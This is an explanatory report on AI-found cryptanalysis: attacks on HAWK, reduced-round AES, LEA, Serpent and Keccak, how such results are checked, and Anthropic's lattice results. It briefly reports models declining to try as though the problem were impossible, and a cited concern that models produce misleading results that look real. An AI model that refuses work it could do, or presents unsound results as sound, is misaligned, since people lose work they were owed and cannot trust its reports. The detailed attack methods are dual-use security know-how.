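These vectors generate the square grid of whole-number points, whose shortest vectors have length 1. An attacker searches for vectors of that length and finds x = 1, y = −1, which gives 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, and x = 1, y = −2, which gives 5 − 12 + 8 = 1. The two are perpendicular, so the attacker can use them as axes, and the secret vectors become (2, −1) and (1, −1). This is a mirror image of the real key, and it works just as well for forging signatures.

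HAWK hides a grid like this in 1,024 dimensions in its smaller proposed version and 2,048 in the larger. The work needed to find the short vectors by known methods grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Why a symmetry helps

An automorphism of a lattice is a symmetry, a way of moving the lattice onto itself without changing any lengths. A square grid stays the same if someone reflects it across its horizontal axis, for instance. In the example, that reflection turns the combination (x, y) into

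(3x + 2y, −4x − 3y).

If the attacker learned this rule, they could find one of the two short vectors from before with school algebra instead of a search. A combination that the reflection leaves unchanged must satisfy 3x + 2y = x, so y = −x. The smallest nonzero solution is (1, −1), which is that short vector.

In HAWK, the vectors that a suitable symmetry leaves unchanged form a lattice with half as many dimensions, which the attacker still has to search, but with far less work. In *HAWK* (2025), van Gent and Pulles proved that an attacker who knew such a symmetry could reduce the work to its square root or less, which would at least halve the number of security bits. Some symmetries are obvious from HAWK's design, but they don't help the attacker, and nobody knew how to find one that did.

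Mythos Preview found a way. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack. The entries in a HAWK key are polynomials in a number ζ, with n whole-number coefficients, where n is 512 or 1,024 in the proposed versions. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power and leaves the even ones alone. If B is the secret key, written as a two-by-two matrix, and τ(B) is the key after this change, then the matrix

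V = B^−1 · τ(B)

yields a useful symmetry. The attacker can't use this formula, because it contains the secret. But V also satisfies two sets of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. Their whole-number solutions form a new lattice with only n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

The new lattice is also unusually regular. In suitable coordinates, it is a grid with one spacing in n/2 + 1 directions and a spacing √2 times as large in the other n/2 − 1. Straznickas and Weis could therefore adapt a method that Ducas developed for square grids. The method never needs to search in more than n/2 + 1 dimensions, and it returns n + 2 shortest vectors. Checking which of their entries are odd eliminates all but V and −V. The method of van Gent and Pulles then produces a working key.

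### How much weaker HAWK became

HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers published as a challenge for attackers. The table compares the best earlier attack with the new one. The "One search" figures are standard estimates of the work needed to find a shortest vector in the largest dimension required. The "Whole attack" figures count logic gates, and the new ones are upper limits.

| Version | Search dimension, before | Search dimension, now | One search, before | One search, now | Whole attack, before | Whole attack, now |
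| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^62 | 2^38 | not given | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^132 | 2^75 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^274 | 2^150 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

By Anthropic's count, the work needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic also says the attack halved HAWK's key strength. That is roughly true of a single search, but the upper limits for the whole attack fall by less because they allow for millions of searches. Straznickas and Weis estimate that a real attack would take about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024, close to half the original exponents. These estimates are based on heuristics and have not been proven.

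They also ran the attack, which recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores. HAWK's own software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. They did not attempt HAWK-512, which remains far too strong to break this way.

The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but HAWK appealed mainly because it was small and fast. The Hacker News reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, though AI-found results on other lattice problems followed in November 2026. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, a separate paper by Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), describes an algorithm that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, and so break every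 version, if four heuristic assumptions about numbers are correct.

### How the agents found the attack

Anthropic ran several copies of Mythos Preview in an isolated environment where they could exchange messages. The researcher in charge had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two of the agents found the main idea together. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other worked out how to use it, and after more messages both agreed that the attack worked.

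Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours over a week and cost roughly $100,000 in model time. The agents had written a program that recovered keys, so the researcher didn't need to judge the mathematics unaided. Straznickas and Weis describe the human contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work.

The attack required very little new mathematics. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown what a symmetry could do, Ducas had shown how to search a hidden grid, and NIST had encouraged researchers to look more closely at the structure behind HAWK. But the earlier attacks that Straznickas and Weis know of used only one symmetry of the underlying numbers, complex conjugation, which in the same construction gives a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions instead of n. The agents made a real discovery by combining existing tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.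 Their success suggests that someone with enough time might find other attacks by combining published results.

### Meeting in the middle of AES

The second target was AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. The best attacks on it are meet-in-the-middle attacks, which save time by storing results in a table. Suppose a cipher encrypts a message twice, using a different 8-bit key each time. There are 65,536 pairs of keys to try. An attacker who has a plaintext and its ciphertext can instead encrypt the plaintext with all 256 first keys and store the results, then decrypt the ciphertext with all 256 second keys and look for a value already in the table. This takes 512 operations instead of tens of thousands, though a few wrong pairs may also match and need a second check.

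For 7-round AES, the table describes four rounds in the middle. The attacker considers 256 inputs to these rounds, differing in only one byte, and records one byte of each output. There are 2^2048 possible lists of 256 bytes, but according to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Demirci and Selçuk found in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of these lists. Later attacks reduced the table to 2^88 entries by using only message pairs whose differences follow a particular path.

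With the table ready, the attacker guesses some key bytes in the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and checks whether the resulting list is in the table. A match means the guess is probably right. The amount of work depends on how many key bytes the attacker has to guess.

In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir eliminated one of these guesses. The guessed byte affects only the order of the list, so they stored how often each value appears instead. The lists 3, 7, 7, 1 and 7, 1, 3, 7 then have the same fingerprint. By 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean had reduced the attack to 2^99 operations with 2^105 chosen plaintexts. But for each candidate, they still had to try all 256 values of another key byte on the output side.

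### The Möbius Bridge

Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that eliminates this guess too. It uses the way AES's substitution table works. The table first replaces each byte with its reciprocal in a special number system with 256 elements, then applies a simpler, linear step and adds a constant. Because of this structure, the values in the attacker's table and those from the ciphertexts satisfy

g = s²·d^−1 ⊕ s.

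Here d is a value behind an entry in the table, g is the corresponding value the attacker calculates from the ciphertexts, and s is an unknown byte that stays the same for the whole list. After the attacker takes the reciprocals of the d values, the two lists differ only by a constant factor and a constant shift.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how to remove both effects. Multiplying each entry in the list 1, 2, 4, 8 by 3 and adding 5 gives 8, 11, 17, 29. Subtracting one entry from another removes the 5, and dividing one such difference by another removes the 3. In the first list, (2 − 1)/(8 − 4) = 1/4. In the second, (11 − 8)/(29 − 17) = 3/12 = 1/4. Someone who doesn't know the 3 or the 5 can therefore still see that the lists match.

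The attacker doesn't know which entries correspond, however, so the fingerprint must not depend on order. The agents solved this by taking the difference between every pair of entries, raising it to a power m, and adding up the results. If P_m is this sum for the ciphertext list and Q_m is the sum for the reciprocals behind the table entry, then P_m = s^(2m)·Q_m. The unknown byte cancels when two such sums are combined:

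P_m^n / P_n^m = Q_m^n / Q_n^m.

Twelve of these ratios make a fingerprint that fits in twelve bytes. A later version gets the same effect more efficiently by rewriting both lists in a standard form. The model generated the name "Möbius Bridge" for the idea, after the mathematical term for this kind of transformation.

Eliminating a guess among 256 values should make the attack 256 times faster, but calculating the first version of the fingerprint directly took so long that it cancelled the gain. The agents then found several shortcuts that cut the calculation for each table entry from about 2^19 table lookups to about 2^8.6. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the improved attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how they count, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

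### Why the AES result matters less

The new attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walk-through of the result, calculates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Collecting the data was already the largest part of the attack, and the improvement doesn't reduce it. An older version of the attack needs only 2^97 chosen plaintexts and 2^99 operations, so it still takes less total work than the new one if the victim's encryptions are counted.

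The attack on HAWK is therefore much more important than the attack on AES. NIST might have standardised HAWK, and the attack showed that it was far weaker than its designers had thought and included working code for the smallest version. The AES attack modestly improves a method that was already impossible to use, and it does not affect the full ten-round cipher. Cryptanalysts still value it because new results on AES are rare and the technique may apply to other ciphers.

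In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson thinks that the more significant result may be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack on AES. One failed search can't prove that no better attack exists, but this one is at least mild evidence in AES's favour, because the model had a great deal of computing time and the published literature.

People could have found the bridge too. On 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, four academics submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also speeds up the 2013 attack by exploiting the reciprocals in AES's substitution table. The timing suggests that they had been working on it before the announcement. They write that the cross-ratio property had "surprisingly remained unexamined" for attacks of this kind, even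 though mathematicians knew it well.

### Persuading the model to try

Mythos Preview's early attempts to improve on the existing attacks on AES ended with messages saying that someone would have to change the target, and that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model then rewrote the software that organised its agents so that it instructed them to look for new ideas.

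This led to some progress on six rounds, and the researcher asked for seven. The agents worked almost entirely on their own for the next three days. The researcher sent only three substantial messages, none containing any cryptography, which told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for hard results. The agents found the Möbius Bridge at the end of those three days and spent several more refining it. They produced about a billion tokens in total, which cost roughly $100,000.

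Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) is the model's own edited account of the run in which the idea first appeared, and it describes how the agents divided the work. Earlier agents had tried about 200 variations on known attacks, none of which beat the best published ones. They left notes for later agents, including proofs that certain approaches could not work. The agent in this run had 24 hours, 30 processor cores and a copy of six-round AES with a hidden key. It could check a guessed key only 16 times, so it could not search for the key by trying guesses.

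The agent's instructions were to act as an inventor and find a whole new family of attacks, without using any of five existing families as its main approach. One of the excluded families was attacks with large precomputed tables, which include meet-in-the-middle attacks. The idea from the run improved that kind of attack. The agent didn't find a new family, but the instructions may have helped by stopping it from repeating what the others had already tried.

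Other researchers have seen the same reluctance. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, call it "authority hallucination". A model reads that an approach has stalled and concludes that the cipher can't be attacked, when the obstacle may affect only one version of the approach. In their system, one agent argues that a route still exists, and separate agents check the results independently. The system found thirteen practical results, including collisions in a reduced version of the hash function Keccak. The model time for all thirteen cost less than $1,000, excluding the computing needed to run the attacks. A discovery of this kind may therefore cost far less than Anthropic's did, at least when the target is weak enough for agents to test their ideas by running them.

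Encouragement may also lead to more false claims, so someone has to check the results. Nobody could check the AES attack by running it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

### Attacks on LEA and Serpent

Anthropic's researchers then tried other ciphers, and some of the resulting attacks were practical. LEA, a cipher for small devices, is part of an international standard. It has 24 rounds, and the neural networks described in the previous section could barely detect a pattern after 11. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview's attack recovers the key from fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, or about 17 gigabytes of data, and takes less than an hour on a modern desktop computer.

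Serpent, a finalist in the competition that chose AES, has 32 rounds. Published attacks on six rounds of its 128-bit version needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a practical attack that recovers the full key, but doesn't say how much data or time the attack needs.

Both attacks leave the full ciphers safe, falling 11 rounds short for LEA and 26 for Serpent. Anthropic announced them without technical papers. For LEA, it was still working out exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and whether the method extends to 14 rounds. Anthropic bases its confidence in the LEA attack on running it against randomly chosen keys and checking that it finds them.

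If the figures hold up, the LEA attack is a much larger advance than the one on AES, because it turns an attack that nobody could carry out into one that needs only a desktop computer. The AES attack still can't be carried out, after a similar effort to improve it. Anthropic argues that many ciphers have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and the LEA result is consistent with that. But Mythos Preview's gains on other targets were small, less than a factor of ten for attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

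## Checking attacks found by AI

Anthropic's researchers could test the LEA attack by choosing a random key and waiting for the program to find it. They couldn't test the attack on 7-round AES this way, because nobody can carry out its 2^89 operations. That attack exists only as an argument, which people have to check. Language models can now produce such arguments much faster than people can check them.

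### Attacks that run and attacks that don't

Anyone can easily test a recovered signing key by signing a message with it and checking the signature with the public key. Attackers could cheat by claiming to have recovered a key they had generated themselves, but a skeptic can rule this out by running the attack on a new key. This is practical for HAWK-256, where Anthropic's released code should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server, according to The Hacker News.

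The AES attack took much more effort to check. Anthropic says its researchers, who are not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate it and write the paper. The model had tested the attack's central idea by computation, but such a test doesn't establish how much work the whole attack takes. The claimed gain is a factor of 200 to 800, so an overlooked step that multiplied the work by 256 would cancel most or all of it. For HAWK-256, the claimed gain is a factor of about 67 million, and a mistake large enough to cancel it would have kept the program from ever finishing.

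On his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green questioned how real the AES speed-up is, because the full details might change the running time, which nobody can measure. He found models good at producing real results but "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". The AES attack does have some independent support, because the four academics who submitted their own paper on 29 July used the same property of the substitution table to speed up the same 2013 attack. The central idea is therefore probably sound, even if Anthropic's exact figures are harder to confirm.

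### Demanding a working example first

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a method designed to address this problem in November 2026. One of them, Xiaoyun Wang, led the team that found the first collisions in the hash function MD5. Cryptanalysts traditionally work out an attack on paper, perhaps one needing 2^150 operations, and run a small version only as an illustration. Liu and colleagues found that language models working this way miscount the free variables in their equations, leave out some of the resources an attack needs, or change the problem without noting it. People then have to find the error in dozens of pages of algebra.

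They therefore reversed the order. A researcher first specifies the target exactly, including the number of rounds, what the attacker may do and what counts as success, and sets a computing limit, such as 2^40 operations. The agents look for an attack on a weakened version of the cipher that can run within this limit, then write the program and run it. If the program produces a witness, the reasoning behind the attack was probably right, and nobody has to check the algebra by hand. The agents then add a round or enlarge the cipher's state, starting from an attack they know works.

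The method also has to counter two opposite failures. One is the "authority hallucination" described in the previous section, in which a model abandons a route because the literature describes it as closed. One agent questions such conclusions by asking which assumption made the route fail and proposing small experiments. It can also recommend starting a new agent that hasn't seen the failed attempts, but it cannot approve a result or change the target.

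Liu and colleagues call the other failure "reasoning hallucination", meaning a derivation with a subtle error. To catch these errors, separate agents act as referees for the mathematics, the code and the scope of each claim. A referee receives only the specification, the claim and the evidence for it. It can't read the other agents' discussion or use their code, so it has to rebuild the cipher and the tests. This makes the referee less likely to repeat a mistake the others share. The attack can't advance until the agents have resolved the referees' blocking objections.

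### A collision that had been open for 15 years

The team's best-known result concerns Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash functions. Keccak keeps a state of b bits. It mixes each piece of the message into r of these bits, leaves the other c bits untouched, and then scrambles the whole state. The capacity, c, largely determines how secure the function is.

*The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest*, by the Keccak Team, sets public challenges on versions of Keccak with few rounds and a capacity of only 160 bits. In the collision challenges, the hash is also 160 bits long. Hashing n random messages gives about n²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 2^−160, so a random search for a collision takes about 2^80 hashes.

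*6 rounds, width 1600, collision* (Song, 2017) reported a six-round collision in Keccak with a 1600-bit state, which took about 2^50 evaluations. The Keccak Team confirmed it in *First 6-round collision challenge solved* (2017). But the same challenge with an 800-bit state had been open since 2011. The Keccak Team notes that smaller versions are harder to break because the attacker has less freedom in choosing the message while the capacity stays the same.

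Liu and colleagues' agents first tried to exploit symmetry. The 800-bit state consists of 25 words of 32 bits and is symmetric if the second half of every word repeats the first half. Keccak's rounds preserve this symmetry except when they add a constant that differs from round to round, so attacks that start from a symmetric state lose the symmetry almost at once. The agents' best attack at this stage needed 2^79.63 operations, barely fewer than a random search needs, and the model concluded that no practical attack existed.

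A researcher then told the model that there was definitely a method, "because I know someone has already solved it". This was untrue, as nobody had published a solution. The model's response raised the question of whether the state had to be symmetric at the start or only in the middle. It found asymmetric messages whose irregularities cancel those from the round constants, so that the state becomes symmetric after three rounds. In the last round, the 160 bits that determine the hash can take only 2^101 values instead of 2^160. A collision search takes about 2^50.8 attempts, which Liu and colleagues equate to 2^49.46 computations of the six-round function. This was feasible on their computer cluster, and the contest's leaderboard now lists the result. Liu and colleagues later replaced the false claim in their method with instructions that don't rely on fiction.

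Before the final search, the referees had caught an error that would have made the search program report many false successes. To save memory, the program turns each output into the next message and runs until two such chains meet. If it keeps fewer than 101 bits of each output, two different outputs can lead to the same message, and the chains then meet without a collision.

### The thirteen results

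The other results cover further versions of Keccak and hash functions built from AES. There are two standard ways to build these. Matyas–Meyer–Oseas (MMO) hashing encrypts each message block with the previous hash value as the key, then XORs the result with the block:

H_i = AES_{H_{i−1}}(M_i) ⊕ M_i.

Davies–Meyer (DM) hashing uses the message block as the key and encrypts the previous hash value. In a semi-free-start collision, the attacker may also choose the starting hash value, which any real hash function fixes in advance. A preimage is a message with a given hash. Contestants must find preimages of 80-bit hashes.

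| Target | Rounds | Result | Best earlier practical result or estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keccak, 800 bits, collision | 6 | 2^49.46 operations | Random search, 2^80.33 |
| Keccak, 800 bits, collision | 5 | Two messages of equal length | Messages of unequal length |
| Keccak, 1600 bits, collision | 6 | 2^38.52 operations, equal length | About 2^50, unequal length |
| Keccak, 1600 bits, collision | 5 | Equal length, under a millisecond | Messages of unequal length |
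| Keccak, 200 bits, collision of the whole state | 2 | About 10 minutes | Required a round constant of zero |
| Keccak, 200 bits, preimage | 2 | 477-bit message | 517-bit message |
| Keccak, 200 bits, preimage | 3 | 2 hours 37 minutes, with nonstandard constants | Random search, 2^80 |
| Keccak, 1600 bits, preimage | 5 | 5 hours 35 minutes, with nonstandard constants | Random search, 2^80 |
| AES-128 MMO, semi-free-start collision | 7 | Seconds on a laptop | 2^56 in theory; 6 rounds in practice |
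| AES-128 MMO, fixed-start collision | 6 | About 2^48 operations | None in practice |
| AES-128 DM, semi-free-start collision | 6 | 308 seconds on a laptop | 5 rounds |
| AES-128 DM, fixed-start collision, one block | 3 | Under 3 milliseconds | 3 rounds |
| AES-128 DM, fixed-start collision, two blocks | 4 | 157 and 590 seconds | 3 rounds |

None of these attacks threatens a standard. Every function in the SHA-3 standard uses 24 rounds, a 1600-bit state and a capacity of at least 256 bits, so the 200-bit and 800-bit versions are not part of it. AES-128 has ten rounds.

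The results also differ in importance. The six-round Keccak collisions and the six- and seven-round AES collisions are substantial advances, while the three-round DM collision only matches earlier work. The two preimages with nonstandard constants are further from the real function than their round counts suggest. Keccak's constants come from a simple generator, and the contest lets attackers use any consecutive rounds of the real function. These two attacks use the constants that the generator would produce from round 73 or 93 onwards, although the real functions have only 24 and 18 rounds. The scope referees insisted on labelling these attacks separately. Liu and colleagues also list the five-round preimage as previously open, but the Keccak Team credits human researchers, including Liu's co-author Hongbo Yu, with a five-round preimage in October 2025.

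Finding a seven-round AES collision in seconds is a very different problem from Anthropic's attack on seven rounds, so the speed doesn't show that the collision attack is better. Anthropic's attacker has to find a secret key, whereas in MMO hashing the key is public, and in a semi-free-start collision the attacker chooses it.

### Checking a witness yourself

The six-round MMO collision is short enough to print:

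| Item | Value in hexadecimal |
| --- | --- |
| Starting value | 655aad35a1416d9ca3c3068a4b9ceb3d |
| First message | 9f80b4980381ee0bf0a0bb6d817af843 |
| Second message | 9f80cd980381ee0b43a0bb6d817af843 |
| Shared hash | 12a40539bdff08c1e9b42e2f0e9a35e6 |

Readers can check the collision with any AES program that lets them set the number of rounds to six. As in the full cipher, the last round should omit the step that mixes each column. Encrypting the first message with the starting value as the key, then XORing the result with the message, should give the hash in the table. The second message, which differs from the first in only two of its 16 bytes, should give the same hash. The starting value comes from applying a standard hash function to a public label, so it would have been hard for the attackers to choose a convenient one.

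Liu and colleagues published 25 witnesses for the thirteen results, with scripts that check all of them in under a tenth of a second. Sceptics don't have to trust those scripts, because the Keccak contest has its own checking function. Song submitted the 2017 collision as a line of code that calls this function.

A witness doesn't show how it was found, so the claims that agents did all the derivations and that model time cost less than $1,000 rest on the researchers' own account. Liu and colleagues released an early version of their software, but they expect it to perform worse than their own runs did. They also suggest comparing their system with a single agent on the same computing budget, but report no such comparison. The evidence for the collisions is therefore excellent, but the evidence that the referees and other special roles made them possible is much weaker.

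A working attack on a weak version confirms that the method works on that version and makes estimates for more rounds more believable. It doesn't prove that a stronger version can be broken, so people still have to check those estimates. Liu and colleagues sensibly counted only attacks with witnesses among their thirteen results and published their theoretical estimates separately.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

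A proof in Lean could replace some of the human checking of attacks that nobody can run. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks each proof, so readers don't need to trust whoever wrote it (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026).

Such proofs would catch many ordinary errors. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its model, and it later withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of those three did.

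Checking that the theorem states the right thing is harder. For example, it is easy to prove that a short, fast program exists that prints a collision for full SHA3-256. There are more possible messages than hashes, so two messages must share a hash, and a program could contain both. But nobody knows such a pair. A useful theorem about an attack would have to specify the program and bound the number of steps it takes.

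For the AES attack, the theorem would also have to define what counts as a step, including table lookups, and state how often the attack succeeds. If an attack relies on unproven heuristics, as the cost estimates for larger HAWK keys do, the theorem has to include them as assumptions. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not whether they are true. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if a model writes the proofs.

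A reviewer can check part of this mechanically. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes checks that the code compiles, that the build includes the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The last check is needed because an added axiom could assume the result. Lean itself can also have faults, and Xena mentions a kernel error that became known in 2026.

These checks can be slow even when they are routine. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) examined the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 175,187 files and took 52 hours to compile on 20 cores. A critic had objected that one condition in the proof was true by definition and therefore meaningless. Schiller answered that a meaningless intermediate step can't invalidate the result if the final statement is correct and a sound kernel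 has accepted the proof. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the final statement.

However, anyone who wants to reuse part of a proof has more to read. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) found that the AI-written proof of that theorem is complete, but that its intermediate results don't always match the papers they come from, and some cover only a special case. Cryptanalysts often build new attacks from parts of old ones, so they would face the same problem.

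Formal proofs are still rare in cryptanalysis, but small ones can already be quick to write. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes how a cryptographer and an AI system worked together on a published method for measuring how well a cipher's mixing step spreads changes. They verified the method's main claim in two days with about 2,000 lines of Lean, and made explicit the conditions under which it holds.

### The strain on human reviewers

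Anthropic predicts that reviewers will become the bottleneck in cryptography, as they already have in software security, where models find bugs faster than people can sort and fix them. Reviewers have to judge whether a result is new and useful as well as correct, and neither Lean nor a witness can establish novelty or usefulness. Xena noted in November, a month after OpenAI released its Lean code, that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on it.

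Conferences may soon receive far more papers than they can review, even if the papers are correct. An applied cryptographer commenting on Cryptography Engineering expects models to produce competent papers that combine two known protocols, prove the combination secure and include working code. Such papers are useful and take skilled people a long time to write. The commenter hopes machine-checked proofs will become the default, but expects universities and conferences to adapt slowly.

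Reviewers can also use AI. Asher had one agent compare each selected result with its source and another challenge the comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of lattice results. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the papers came with Lean proofs, but that these don't establish every published claim or show that an attack is practical. The cryptographers had the results for two weeks before they published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main attack was far too large to run, so they used AI models to help optimise it and estimate the resources it would need against real keys.

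## AI-found results on post-quantum lattice cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on the lattice mathematics behind the US post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside cryptographers had two weeks to assess the results, which are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government. The main result is a quantum algorithm that would be faster than every earlier attack on this kind of lattice if keys were far larger, but it is slower than guessing against the keys people use.

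### What the two standards do

ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key by encrypting a random 256-bit value. ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both were among NIST's first three post-quantum standards, completed in August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

ML-KEM has spread faster than ML-DSA. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an analysis from the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) says that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM. Signal, iMessage and the remote-login program OpenSSH also use or support it. Its adoption is urgent because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a large quantum computer exists. Signatures are less urgent because nobody can forge one in a conversation that has already ended. So far, ML-DSA has appeared mainly in software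 and certificate signing.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

In an unstructured LWE scheme, every coefficient in the public equations is an independent random number. ML-KEM instead groups the coefficients into polynomials of n = 256 terms and multiplies them by the rule that x^n counts as −1. With n = 4, for example, multiplying 2 + 5x + x² + 3x³ by x gives

2x + 5x² + x³ + 3x⁴ = −3 + 2x + 5x² + x³.

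The coefficients (2, 5, 1, 3) have become (−3, 2, 5, 1). Each moved one place to the right, and the last wrapped around to the front with its sign changed. Repeating this gives four rows of coefficients from a single polynomial.

The smallest version of ML-KEM uses a 512 × 512 matrix of coefficients, which would have 262,144 independent entries in an unstructured scheme. ML-KEM builds the whole matrix from four polynomials with 1,024 coefficients in total, which makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster.

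Such a scheme has a degree n, which is the length of each polynomial, and a rank k, which is the number of polynomials in the secret. Ring-LWE is the case k = 1, and Module-LWE allows larger k. The three versions of ML-KEM have k = 2, 3 and 4.

The structure may also help an attacker. Multiplying by x is a symmetry of these lattices, and the attack that broke HAWK exploited a symmetry. Until now, the most practical attacks on lattice schemes had ignored the structure. Cryptographers therefore assumed that a structured lattice was as hard to attack as an unstructured one of the same size.

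Some people had always thought relying on lattices was a gamble. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026), who works on the theory of quantum computing, recalls asking in 2022, when NIST chose its lattice schemes, "why dance on the ledge?" instead of accepting larger keys. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

### The four papers

Anthropic credits the results to an unreleased Claude research model. AI models also wrote Lean proofs of the 132 main theorems, according to *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026).

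The proofs matter because it is easy to be wrong about quantum attacks on lattices. In August 2026, Daniel Simon announced an even faster quantum algorithm. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon showed that the algorithm itself could not work, so no change to the proof could fix it (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

Thomas Espitau, a lattice specialist at PQShield, describes the contents of Anthropic's papers in Design & Reuse's *Did Anthropic break PQC?* The main paper gives quantum algorithms for three problems over polynomials whose degree n is a power of two:

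- Module-LWE with a small rank k.
- Module-SIS with a small rank. SIS, the short integer solution problem, asks for small multipliers, not all zero, that make a list of random vectors add up to zero modulo q.
- Recovering secret keys from NTRU lattices, the type behind Falcon, which NIST is standardising as FN-DSA.

These algorithms exploit the polynomial structure, whereas SALSA depended on secrets with very few nonzero entries.

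The other three papers support the security of cryptography based on unstructured lattices by proving new reductions between lattice problems. One shows that if finding the shortest vectors in a lattice is hard, then so are LWE and SIS, the problems that cryptographers build on. People have studied the shortest-vector search longer, and a scheme that rests on it has fewer separate ways to fail.

Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) considers this meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured schemes. The strength of the evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

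### Quasi-polynomial growth

If we ignore some smaller factors, the running time of the new algorithm is

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed k, this is called quasi-polynomial time. It lies between polynomial time, where the exponent is a constant, and exponential time, where n itself is in the exponent. The table gives an example of each.

| n | Polynomial, n^3 | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log2 n) | Exponential, 2^n |
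| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 65,536 | 2^48 | 2^256 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^60 | 2^400 | 2^1,048,576 |

Doubling n squares the work required for an exponential attack, so lengthening keys is an efficient defence. It is much less efficient against a quasi-polynomial attack. In the third column, squaring the attacker's work from 2^64 to 2^128 requires increasing n to about 2,550, ten times its original value.

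This statement concerns asymptotic security, meaning how the attacker's work grows as keys get longer without limit. Aaronson was also writing about asymptotic security when he concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Users of ML-KEM need to know its concrete security, which is the number of operations needed to attack a key of a particular size.

### From the formula to a real cost

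It is tempting to put n = 256 into the formula. Since log2 256 = 8, setting poly(k) to 1 gives 256^8 = 2^64 operations, only 16 times the limit that Fluri and colleagues set for a feasible attack. But nothing in the formula says that poly(k) is 1, or that the logarithm has base 2. With natural logarithms, the result would be 2^44. The polynomial makes far more difference:

| If poly(k) were | ML-KEM-512 (k = 2) | ML-KEM-768 (k = 3) | ML-KEM-1024 (k = 4) |
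| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k | 2^128 | 2^192 | 2^256 |
| k² | 2^256 | 2^576 | 2^1,024 |
| k³ | 2^512 | 2^1,728 | 2^4,096 |
| k⁴ | 2^1,024 | 2^5,184 | 2^16,384 |

Every row is consistent with the published running time, and would still be if all its exponents were multiplied by ten. Determining the actual amount of computation requires counting the algorithm's steps.

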